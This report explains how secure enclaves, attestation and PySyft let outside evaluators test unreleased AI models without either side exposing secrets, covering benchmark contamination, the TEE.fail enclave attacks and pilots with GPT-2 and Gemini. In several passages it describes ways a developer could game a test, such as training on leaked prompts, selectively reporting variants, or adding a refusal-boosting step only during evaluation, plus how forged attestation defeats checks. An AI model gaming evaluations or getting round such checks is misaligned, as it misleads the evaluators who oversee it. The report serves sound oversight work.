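# Privacy-enhancing technologies and data protection trustmarks in AI safety evaluation

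## Who holds what when an outsider tests an AI system

Privacy-enhancing technologies, or PETs, are techniques that let people use data for an agreed purpose while limiting what the other parties learn from it. A data protection trustmark is a certificate that an organisation earns when an audit finds that its handling of personal data meets a published standard. Both matter in AI safety evaluation because an outside test of an AI system usually requires someone to hand over something valuable: the model, the test questions or records about real people. Such tests have become common. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that increasingly rely on outside evaluators to judge whether a new model is safe enough to release.

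Suppose a research institute has written a few hundred questions about dangerous chemistry and wants to know whether a company's unreleased model would give useful answers. The institute has never published the questions, because a well-chosen set could help someone with bad intentions and because the test stops measuring much once the questions turn up in a model's training data. The company has never let a copy of the model leave its own servers, and neither side wants to be the first to share what it holds.

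The case is hypothetical but closely resembles a real pilot. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot with a Google DeepMind model, using prompts that no model had processed before, on chemical, biological and other hazards.

### The parties and what they stand to lose

The developer, the organisation that built the model, holds the model weights. These are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who has them and the accompanying code can run the model. Developers invest heavily in producing the weights, and a thief could also remove the safety training. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator with only partial access, who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, can work out details of its size and architecture. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to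 another. Chemistry tests often need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and developers are especially concerned about misuse of that version.

The evaluator runs the test. The questions may belong to the evaluator or to a separate benchmark owner (a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method). Both fear that the questions will be exposed. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) note that secret prompts could be the intellectual property on which a private auditing firm builds its business, and that a developer who obtains them can train its system to do well on the test. Evaluators may also face claims of copyright or contract violation, which NTIA, a US government agency, lists among the dangers of this work in *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*.

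A deployer is a company that offers a product based on someone else's model, such as a hospital with a chatbot for patients. Deployers often hold the most realistic test material because they have real users' conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions financial records, health data, confidential business plans and proprietary research among the material its customers handle. A hospital that wants an outsider to test its chatbot on real questions has to keep the outsider from seeing patients' private information.

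The patients are the remaining party. They usually take no part in the negotiation, and they suffer the harms that follow a leak, such as public exposure or discrimination. The chemistry test involves no patients.

### Two ways to run the test

Until recently, an evaluator and a developer had two options. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for confidential testing, writes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that both required one side to take the risk.

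Usually the evaluator has to reveal its test questions to the developer. It sends them to the developer's interface, and they arrive in readable form on the servers that run the model, so the evaluator relies on a promise to protect them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives an example of the terms. OpenAI offered outside testers early versions of its models, some with fewer safety measures, and "zero-data retention where needed". The testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI released, its confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and whatever the tester created by using them. Those clauses protect the developer, while the evaluator depends mostly on the retention setting to protect its questions.

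OpenAI says that under that setting it keeps neither prompts nor responses once it has processed a request, its staff cannot review them, and it does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which the law requires companies to report. OpenAI also says that some recent deployments of frontier models have required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content for safety monitoring. Such monitoring is meant to catch activity like a burst of questions about chemical weapons, so the institute may find it harder than most customers to get a no-logging promise.

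In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing for Google DeepMind, say that no-logging protocols and contracts "have long kept external test prompts confidential". But in their technical paper on the same pilot, Trask, Messing and colleagues warn that prompts could still slip by accident into a later training run, though they cite no case in which that happened under such a contract. Their concern is that an evaluator has no way to check. The people raising it have a stake in the remedy, since Google rents out the hardware and OpenMined makes the software.

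Handing over the weights shifts the risk from the evaluator to the developer. The institute runs the model on its own computers, so its questions stay private. This is trivial for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. For a proprietary model, it means that someone else holds a copy of a very valuable file, with only a contract to stop further copying. Holding the weights also gives the evaluator deeper access to the model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access (sending questions and reading answers), grey-box access (a limited view of the model's internals) and white-box access (full access, including the ability to retrain the model), and they argue that deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify which of these it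 means.

Developers almost never agree to hand over a model's weights to keep an evaluator's questions secret. Trask, Messing and colleagues say that some evaluators work directly with weights on high-stakes tests, but these are mostly people with close ties to the developer, such as its own employees. The researchers know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark. So the institute will almost certainly send its questions through the interface.

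### How much a leaked question matters

Benchmark contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close variants of them, which inflates the model's score. If contamination were rare or harmless, the institute could accept the risk and use the interface.

Training models on benchmark problems was not rare a few years ago. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, examined 31 openly available models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. They had ChatGPT paraphrase the problems, then compared how well each model predicted the original wording and the paraphrase. A model that does far better on the original was probably trained on it. About half of the models showed signs of having been trained on the benchmarks' problems. One small model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly continued the text at every point they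 sampled in 223 GSM8K training problems, 67 MATH training problems and 25 MATH test problems.

Most of that evidence concerns the practice problems that benchmark makers publish for training. Developers may legitimately use these problems, and Xu and colleagues say that their measure "does not imply cheating". The evidence on real test questions is thinner. Xu and colleagues' method can also fail to distinguish a model trained equally often on the practice and test problems from one trained on neither.

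In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how much contamination raises test scores. They trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text mixed with between zero and 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem MATH test set. Scores stayed near those of uncontaminated models up to about 10 copies, then rose sharply at around 100. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

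The gain came entirely from memorization. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to practically zero, where models this small start. More training on fresh text weakened the effect, and in that comparison the larger models lost their advantage sooner, so the relation to size is less simple than the main result suggests.

For the largest model, 100 copies made up roughly 2 percent of the training data. A few hundred chemistry questions that leaked once into a commercial model's training data would be a tiny fraction of that share. On these numbers, a single accidental leak would barely change a score, although one copy did measurably affect how well the models predicted the text of the solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that their models are very small by current standards, that they used one benchmark, and that the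 thresholds may shift at larger scale.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which visitors pose a question and vote between two anonymous answers. Its best-known finding is that Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. This is selective reporting, though people often cite it in discussions of contamination. Keeping the questions secret does not prevent it, because a developer can still get a flattering number by testing many variants and publishing only the best one. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

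Two other results from the same study bear on the institute's choice. Developers who serve their own models to the Arena through an interface receive every prompt that visitors send to those models. Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, with Arena data making up none, 30 percent or 70 percent of the training mix. The versions' win rates against a fixed rival on a set of Arena-style questions were 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent respectively. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not improve. Another AI model judged the Arena-style comparisons, and the researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Still, the experiment suggests that a developer can benefit from a good sample of the kind of questions used in a test, without memorising particular ones.

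None of these studies measured refusals, though chemistry tests often do. With refusals, the distortion would probably make a model look safer than it is, because a model that has learned to refuse those few hundred questions may still answer one that is worded differently.

### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) proposed a finer vocabulary for the institute's problem than "don't share it" or "share it under contract", which are both crude answers. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, fixed in advance, about who should know what, when, and what they may do with it. Such rules are hard to enforce because whoever receives a copy of information controls it from then on, and because the fact a person needs usually comes bundled with others. For example, a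 driving licence shown to prove someone's age also reveals an address.

The framework has five components, which come down to four questions. The table sets them beside the authors' own comparison with a posted letter.

| Question | Component | In a posted letter | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the inputs? | Input privacy | The envelope | Secure enclaves (hardware-protected parts of a computer, with memory encrypted against the machine's own operator); secure multi-party computation (a joint calculation in which no party shows its inputs to the others); homomorphic encryption (calculation on data that stays encrypted) |
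| Who can learn what from the result? | Output privacy | Leaving private matters out of the letter | Differential privacy (random noise that bounds how much one person's record can change a published result) |
| Who can verify it? | Input and output verification | The signature and the wax seal | Digital signatures; zero-knowledge proofs (proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true) |
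| Who decides what may run? | Flow governance | A safe with a combination lock | Secure multi-party computation, with control split among several parties |

In the chemistry test, the inputs are the institute's questions and the developer's weights, and each side wants to hide its own from the other. Even with the inputs hidden, the two sides must still decide how much the result should reveal. If the institute receives every answer in full, it may have dangerous text in its files and enough material to start reverse-engineering the model. If it receives only a score, it cannot check the grading by hand.

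Verification matters to both sides. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) applied the framework to AI models and added what they call the edit problem: the institute needs to know that the model it tested is the one the company will release. The company wants to know that the score came from the code both sides agreed on. A third party that both sides trust could check all this, but it would then know both sides' secrets, and someone would have to oversee it.

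OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes an evaluator who wrote a query, tested it on mock data with the same structure as a developer's private training data, and then submitted it to the developer. This let the evaluator ask a precise question without browsing the private data. But Beers and Toner observe that in the deployments they reviewed, the model's owner kept the right to refuse any question. The tested company can therefore have a veto over the test even if the technical arrangement is perfect.

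### Where a trustmark fits

A trustmark shows that an independent auditor has examined how a company handles personal data. It settles none of the four questions, and a certified company can still read every record it holds. A PET, by contrast, limits what a partner can see, however that partner behaves. The main example of a trustmark in the following chapters is Singapore's Data Protection Trustmark, which auditors have assessed against the national standard SS 714:2025 since July 2025.

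Doing well on one is little evidence of doing well on the other. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues give the example of a malevolent company that learns from people's online activity under flawless encryption and then uses the insights to manipulate them. Conversely, a data protection certificate would do little to reassure the chemistry institute, because its questions are not personal data and a company can protect its customers' records impeccably while still training on another organisation's test questions.

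Someone judging whether a chatbot gave a frightened patient decent advice may need to read what the patient wrote. The hospital can remove names and share fewer conversations, but beyond that it relies on the reader to protect patients' privacy.

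## How a secure enclave lets two parties run a test neither can read

The company that runs a cloud computer can normally read whatever its customers process there. Encryption protects data stored on a disk or sent across a network, but a processor usually has to decrypt the data before it can compute with it, and anyone who controls the machine can then copy the data from memory. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is meant to prevent this by keeping the memory encrypted with a key that the machine's operator never receives.

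In current server chips, an enclave is usually a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so NVIDIA has added a protected mode to its recent GPUs, and the main processor and the GPU encrypt the data they send each other.

The chemistry institute could send its questions and the developer its model weights to one enclave, which would run the test and release only the result. This is a double-blind evaluation because neither side can see what the other sent. Before sending anything, each side needs to know that the enclave is genuine and what its software will do with the data.

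### From the chip to the result

Protection begins at the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and a matching public key lets others check the chip's signatures without being able to forge them. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer also publishes certificates that authenticate each chip's public key, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a real chip. GPUs have an equivalent signing key, and according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, no software on the machine can read the one in the company's Blackwell chips.

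When the institute starts the enclave on a rented machine, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. The chip destroys this key at shutdown and creates a new one at the next start. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory.

The machine also records its software as it starts. The firmware, the core of the operating system, the program that manages applications and the application that will run the test load in that order, and each layer computes a hash of the next before handing over control. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different number. The software layers and the hardware beneath them make up the trusted computing base, which is everything that has to work correctly for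 the enclave's guarantees to hold.

Before uploading a valuable file to a machine that someone else rented, the developer asks for proof of what software the machine is running, a step called remote attestation. The developer's computer sends the enclave a new random number. The chip puts that number and the hashes into a report and signs it. Because the number is new, a dishonest host cannot reuse a report from a day when the machine was running the approved software.

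The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The developer uses this key to set up the encrypted connection for the upload, so only the software described in the signed report can decrypt the weights. If the key were not in the report, the host could show the developer a report from a genuine enclave and then route the weights to an ordinary computer.

The GPU needs its own check, which *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes for NVIDIA's Hopper generation, including the H100 and H200 chips. The GPU receives a random number and returns a signed report, much as the main processor does. The verifier checks the certificates behind the signature and uses an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of them. It then downloads NVIDIA's list of correct hashes for that version of the driver and firmware, and every hash in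 the report must match one on the list.

The weights and the questions become readable inside the enclave only after attestation. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a version in which the model arrives encrypted and its owner keeps the key. A key service compares the attestation result with the owner's policy, which might require particular hashes, recent firmware or a certain kind of hardware. A separate key store then applies its own policy. If both policies are met, the service sends the key in a form that only that enclave can unwrap.

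The institute runs the same checks before it sends its questions. The enclave then performs the test, sends the result to the recipients both sides agreed on, and shuts down.

### What a matching hash proves

If the developer sees the same hash every week, it knows that the software hasn't changed, but it can't tell from the hash what the software does. To find out, it needs to connect the hash to source code that a person can read.

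A compiler turns source code into the file that the machine runs. Two people who compile the same code often get slightly different files, for example because the compiler records the time of day, and different files have different hashes. With a reproducible build, everyone who compiles the published source gets an identical file. The developer's engineers can then read the code, compile it, compute the hash and compare it with the one in the report.

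They can also leave the rebuilding to someone else. Trask and colleagues point out that everyone who rebuilds honestly must get the same value, so one published mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

The lowest layers are an exception, because Intel and AMD keep the source code of their processor firmware closed, so no outsider can rebuild it. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable, since users already depend on the same manufacturer for the signing key. The chip also ties its firmware version to that key, which lets a verifier refuse a machine with outdated firmware. Because every customer's chip runs the same code, a cloud company cannot give one customer a special version. These are good reasons to trust the firmware even if the host is dishonest, but they give little assurance against mistakes by the manufacturer.

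Readable source code also matters because a genuine enclave can run software that gives the data away. Schambach and colleagues describe how this can happen in ordinary practice. Many organisations manage their cloud machines with a program called Kubernetes, whose administrator can open a session inside a protected virtual machine and read its contents, even when the memory encryption is working as designed. They propose releasing secrets only to an individual application that has passed its own attestation, and disabling the functions that copy out memory. Trask and colleagues likewise call for an operating system with no keyboard, screen or remote login.

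### Protecting two users from each other

These measures protect a customer from the company that owns the machine. In the chemistry test, two customers share one enclave, and memory encryption does not protect them from each other. If the institute wrote the program inside, that program could send the institute a copy of the weights, and the attestation report would still be accurate.

Trask and colleagues build the missing protection out of attestation and consent. They illustrate it with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts two numbers, announces whose is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both millionaires read the program and check its hash, and then each uploads a balance. Neither has to trust the other, because they have both read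 the only program that will touch the numbers. (This is a form of secure multi-party computation, which cryptographers can also carry out without a trusted chip.)

An AI test needs much more code, and OpenMined's PySyft software manages the approvals. Both sides upload their code and their secret files. Each reviews what the other submitted, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved it. They also agree in advance whether one or both will receive the result. The side that rented the machine has one extra power, which is to switch it off.

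In the terms of structured transparency, the encryption provides input privacy and the requirement that both parties approve provides flow governance, though the developer can still veto the test.

### When the code is secret as well

The millionaires can read the whole program because it contains nothing secret. A developer's inference code, which turns the weights and a question into an answer, may contain trade secrets, and the institute's grading code may reveal what it is looking for. If both sides keep their code secret, each has to approve code that it isn't allowed to read.

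Trask and colleagues start from the fact that secret code is made largely of ordinary parts. A model's design may be confidential, but if programmers have written it in a public library such as PyTorch or JAX, it consists of a long series of additions, multiplications and similar operations that anyone can look up. Only the way the developer has arranged these operations is secret.

The developer and the institute agree on an allow-list of library functions that only calculate and cannot send data over a network or write it anywhere it could leave the enclave. The developer redacts the sensitive passages of its code, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that those passages call only functions on the list. The institute receives the redacted code with an attestation of that check, and it can hide parts of its own grading code in the same way.

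This check establishes that the hidden code cannot itself send data out of the enclave. But the code still contributes to the result, which does leave the enclave. Suppose the institute has redacted its grading code and will receive the output. That code could in principle use permitted arithmetic to put information about the weights in the result instead of a score. Trask and colleagues want the evaluator's list to exclude functions that leak intellectual property, but they give no rule for recognising one, and whether an addition leaks anything depends on what it adds. A single score can carry very little information, while a file of full answers can carry much more. The two sides therefore need to restrict the form and size of the result as well as the functions. The developer's hidden code is less of a worry here if the developer receives no output.

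An allow-list also doesn't show what the hidden code computes. Using only permitted functions, a developer could add a step that makes refusals more likely during the test and leave that step out of the released product. The institute relies on someone having judged every function on the list correctly, including how it behaves with unexpected input.

A host can sometimes learn things without reading any data, through clues called side channels, such as how long a calculation takes. Schambach and colleagues exclude side channels from the threats their system is designed to stop, although its underlying software blocks some kinds.

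### What the protection costs

Encryption takes time, so a protected GPU usually produces less text per second than an unprotected one. Trask and colleagues put the overhead at under 5 percent, but that figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA post, and they did not measure it in their pilot.

In 2026, NVIDIA released new measurements from running Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, on its B300 hardware with the protection on and off. Across 14 combinations of request length and number of simultaneous requests, the protection reduced throughput, the amount of text produced per second, by 1.0 to 7.5 percent. NVIDIA advertises 98 percent of normal performance, but only two of the 14 combinations reached that level. These results also come from a vendor testing its own product.

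Researchers outside NVIDIA have found larger losses. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the same Qwen model. They work for the firm Confidential.ai, so they are independent of NVIDIA but probably not neutral about the technology. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Anonym and Mozilla used the same type of Google cloud machine as the DeepMind pilot. The *EnclaveX* team ran a comparison on a newer chip.

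| Measured by | Hardware | Model size (parameters) | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | 397 billion | 1.0 to 7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | 397 billion | 1.9 to 11.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 7 billion; 30 billion | 15.0%; 17.5% (published as 17.7%; 21.1%) |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | 8 billion | Roughly 26 to 39% (published as 35 to 63%) |

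The published figures in brackets are higher because they are the difference in speed divided by the speed of the slower, protected run. Wang and colleagues say they calculated theirs this way. Schambach and colleagues appear to have done the same, judging by the delay between words, which grew by similar percentages.

Part of the spread comes from software. Asad and Grunseid found that a single GPU lost 34 to 39 percent with a standard version of a popular serving program, because the protected mode made the GPU wait while the program copied back each piece of text. After they patched the program, the loss on another model nearly disappeared in most settings. Wang and colleagues did not trace the causes of the slowdown they measured, so it is unclear how much of it better software would remove.

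The performance loss also depends on the length of the answers. On a model with 229 billion parameters spread over eight GPUs, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14.4 percent when answers ran to 256 tokens (fragments of words) and 1.1 percent at 2,048 tokens. The overhead comes mainly from encrypted traffic between GPUs while the model reads the question, and a long answer spreads it over more output. A test that draws multiple-choice answers or brief refusals would therefore have a larger percentage loss than one that asks for detailed procedures.

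These losses should matter little for a test of a few hundred chemistry questions, since even the worst of them would make a short job only somewhat longer. Loading the weights slows down far more. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes per second into a protected GPU and 51.6 into an unprotected one. At those rates, moving 397 gigabytes over a single connection would take about two minutes instead of eight seconds, a short delay for a test that lawyers may have spent weeks arranging. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck.

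Very large models are harder to test this way. NVIDIA's protected mode covers up to eight connected GPUs, but Trask and colleagues expect tests of the largest models to need clusters of many machines. Asad and Grunseid report that the protected mode blocks the fast direct transfers between machines that such clusters normally rely on. They didn't measure how much this would slow a test.

### Whom both sides still have to trust

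An enclave reduces the number of parties a user has to trust, but the user still has to trust the chip makers, Intel or AMD for the main processor and NVIDIA for the GPU. If one of them mishandled the keys behind its certificates, or if the secrets in a chip leaked, a fake enclave could pass every check.

Users must also place some trust in the cloud provider. Trask and colleagues describe the arrangement as close to trustless because the provider and the chip maker would have to collude to access the data. A user who thinks collusion is unlikely can feel fairly safe, but that is an assumption about the companies' incentives, which attestation cannot verify.

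Users can check an attestation report themselves, but many leave the job to an attestation service, which could approve a report it should have rejected. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced that customers of Confidential Space, Google's cloud product for joint computations, can now have Intel verify the reports independently of Google. This removes Google from the verification but gives Intel a second role besides making the processor. NIST's prototype relies on Intel even more, for the processor, the attestation service and the key service. One of the draft's three authors works for Intel. Users who already have to trust Intel don't have to trust another company, but a failure at Intel could defeat several checks at once.

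### The physical attacks of 2025

Bartock and colleagues make several of their claims about protection conditional on the platform being up to date and having passed attestation. In autumn 2025 academic researchers disclosed three attacks on enclaves in server chips, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, which showed that a machine can meet that condition and still be unsafe. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on machines with an older type of memory, while TEE.fail also works on current machines, including those that use Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

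TEE.fail broke both guarantees that a double-blind test depends on. The attackers could extract secret keys from an enclave, so its contents were no longer confidential. They could also obtain the keys that sign attestation reports, which let a host produce a valid report for software that isn't running in an enclave. A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, describes a forged report that contained nonsensical hashes and still received Intel's highest trust rating. NVIDIA's GPU protection relies on the main processor's enclave, and SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys let an attacker run AI workloads with no protection.

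The attacks require physical access to the server. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires control of the machine's operating system. These requirements rule out most remote hackers, but a data centre's owner already has both kinds of access. The equipment cost the researchers less than $1,000.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* responds in the same way to a separate report of a physical attack. AMD has made at least one exception. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025, which AMD chose to provide as an extra layer of defence, for another flaw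 that needs physical access. For TEE.fail, the forum post argues that updating Intel's processor code cannot repair the memory encryption.

Schneier, a security technologist, replies that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The vendors can point to technical papers that exclude such attacks, but customers use enclaves largely to protect themselves from whoever runs the machine, and that party usually has physical access to it. Other people's descriptions have made the exclusion still less clear. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a company's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory, which is too strong a claim after TEE.fail.

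The security of the chemistry test therefore depends partly on who owns the data centre, because an attestation report describes the chip and its software but not who can enter the server room. If an independent cloud company hosts the enclave, a physical attack requires help from that company or someone who can get past its guards. If the developer owns the data centre, the institute has to trust the developer not to tamper with its own hardware. In the DeepMind pilot, Google was the developer, the host and the verifier of the attestation report. The evaluators could not inspect all of the code, and outsiders could not reproduce the operating system's builds.

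Even so, an enclave in the developer's own data centre is safer than sending the questions in readable form. Staff with ordinary access cannot read them, and the questions are much less likely to end up in a training set by accident. Stealing them would take a deliberate effort by people with access to the hardware. The enclave does much less to protect the institute from a developer determined to cheat.

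Moving the machine to the institute's premises would expose the weights to the same kind of attack, and few developers would accept that. A neutral host is the obvious compromise, but a developer that runs its own cloud, as Google does, would probably have to put its weights in a competitor's data centre.

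## The pilots that tried this with AI companies

PySyft, the software that collects both sides' approvals before an enclave runs anything, is older than the protected GPUs it now works with. OpenMined has developed it since 2017 as an open-source Python library, with help from more than 400 contributors.

According to OpenMined, much of the work went into practical problems that academic research on privacy technology tends to overlook. For example, two organisations may need to connect without opening new holes in their firewalls, or one may have updated the software when the other hasn't.

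### Dailymotion's recommendations

The early trials with technology companies used social media data. After the terrorist shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, governments, internet companies and civil society groups formed the Christchurch Call to combat extremist content online. In 2022 they started a project to let outside researchers study the algorithms that determine what people see. Beers and Toner describe its first phase, in 2023, when OpenMined worked with the French video site Dailymotion and ran similar projects with Twitter and LinkedIn.

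The researchers wanted to know whether Dailymotion's recommendation algorithm favoured suggestive videos. Dailymotion loaded a table onto a secure server that listed each video's ID, title and tags, and how strongly the algorithm recommended it. The company also gave the researchers mock data so that they could write their code without seeing the real table. They submitted the code with an explanation of how it would answer their question, and Dailymotion approved the request and let the code run. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content.

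This kept Dailymotion's data from the researchers, but Dailymotion could still see their question because it read the code before anything ran. A company in that position could refuse an awkward question or delete awkward records before running the code. Beers and Toner mention that future versions could add checks against deleted logs.

They also say that the setup made an extensive legal review unnecessary because the researchers never saw the data. Their account is probably sympathetic, since they wrote it at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which OpenMined thanks for early funding and support of PySyft.

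### A rehearsal with GPT-2

In 2024, OpenMined ran a test using stand-ins for secrets on both sides. Its partners were staff from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and from the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, this was the first practical test of NVIDIA's H100 enclave for an AI evaluation across two organisations. The chip's protected mode was still in public beta.

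Nothing in the test was confidential. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI published in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's own models. Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, stood in for the institute's secret tests.

Anthropic and the institute each set up a small group of servers to hold their files, while the enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor and an H100. Before the three sites could exchange anything, someone had to change firewall rules to admit traffic from each partner, and each connection needed approval at both ends.

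A researcher then wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of the model and the questions. The code went to both organisations with policies that specified what inputs it could take, who would receive the output and under what conditions it could run. Staff at each organisation read these, checked the enclave's attestation and signed. The model and questions were sent to the enclave over encrypted channels, the code ran, and the result went only to the researcher who had started the job. The enclave then shut down, and both organisations had a log of every action.

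With everyone on one call, creating, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Participants spent 96 percent of that time agreeing on what to run. They spent the other 1 minute and 11 seconds waiting for the machine to move the files in, run the code and deliver the result.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues present the human time as their main finding. They consider the machine's 71 seconds uninteresting because better engineering would shorten them. But the human time would probably be longer in a real test, because in the pilot everyone was available at once, no secrets were at risk, and the code did little more than put questions to a model. The team had also planned to judge the method by how long each organisation took to gather its internal approvals for the pilot. That probably took much longer than half an hour, but they published no figure for it.

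Beers and Toner write that running the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and the dataset were in the enclave. Both accounts can be true, since 71 seconds is less than two hours, but two hours is about a hundred times as long, even without the file transfers included in the 28 minutes. Beers and Toner cite the OpenMined post as their source and don't explain the difference. They may have meant a loose upper limit, or the length of a whole session. The 28-minute figure is the better one to use because it comes from the people who ran the test and timed it to the second.

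The pilot left some things unprotected. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which was harmless with GPT-2, but most developers would not accept this for a commercial model. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, though not its questions.

Larger models would bring a further problem because they run on many GPUs. The timing of the messages between those GPUs might reveal how the model works, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues wrote that this "must be researched and addressed". Beers and Toner were more optimistic, writing that the largest models would require significant engineering but that "the foundational research challenges have already been addressed". The pilot gives little support for that view, since it ran one small public model on one GPU. It did show that a government institute and an AI company could complete the whole approval procedure together.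 OpenMined now says that the pilot produced useful feedback but missed the central milestone of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

### Testing a Gemini model with real secrets

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that outside evaluators had tested one of its proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with prompts that the company could not see. OpenMined supplied the software, PySyft, and the test ran in Google's cloud. The first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran its own test.

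In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage had written that the institute was not exactly trying to be an auditor itself. Its audit pilots were meant to go "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100", and the Gemini test fits that description.

AVERI took its prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. AILuminate tests how a model responds to hazardous requests in 12 categories, from violent crime to specialised advice on health or elections. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts in reserve to rotate into use, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a digest of research and policy news.

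The pilot's prompts came from that reserve and covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The data providers who wrote them worked under strict non-disclosure terms. The prompts had not been widely shared even with members of the MLCommons working groups that define the hazards, some of whom come from AVERI. In their technical report on the pilot, Trask and colleagues don't say how many prompts AVERI used, and they give the benchmark's version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another.

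The test ran on a single virtual machine with Intel's TDX protection and one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. PySyft, NVIDIA's attestation tools and Google's software for running Gemini all ran in the same enclave. Google streamed in the model's weights when the machine started. The program that served the model received requests through a Unix domain socket, which connects programs on the same computer without using a network.

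The procedure was similar to the one used in 2024, and each side could run its steps from an ordinary Python session. The main addition was the allow-list check, which lets either side redact parts of its code.

Trask and colleagues' diagram of the method shows the evaluator receiving only aggregate metrics, but in the pilot AVERI received the model's full responses. AVERI itself encrypted the prompts and decrypted both the prompts and the responses, and its staff graded the responses. OpenMined says that Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses.

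This let AVERI check every grade by hand, but AVERI's staff may also have received any harmful text the model produced. Google gave up little by releasing the answers, since it had made the same model generally available more than a year earlier. Because AVERI graded the answers outside the enclave, the pilot probably did little to test the method's protection for secret grading code.

Much less is known about the Singapore run. The institute used a private set of prompts meant to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context, and OpenMined says the run had the same protections as AVERI's. Trask and colleagues do not report how many prompts there were, who graded the answers or what the institute found.

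### How much of a first it was

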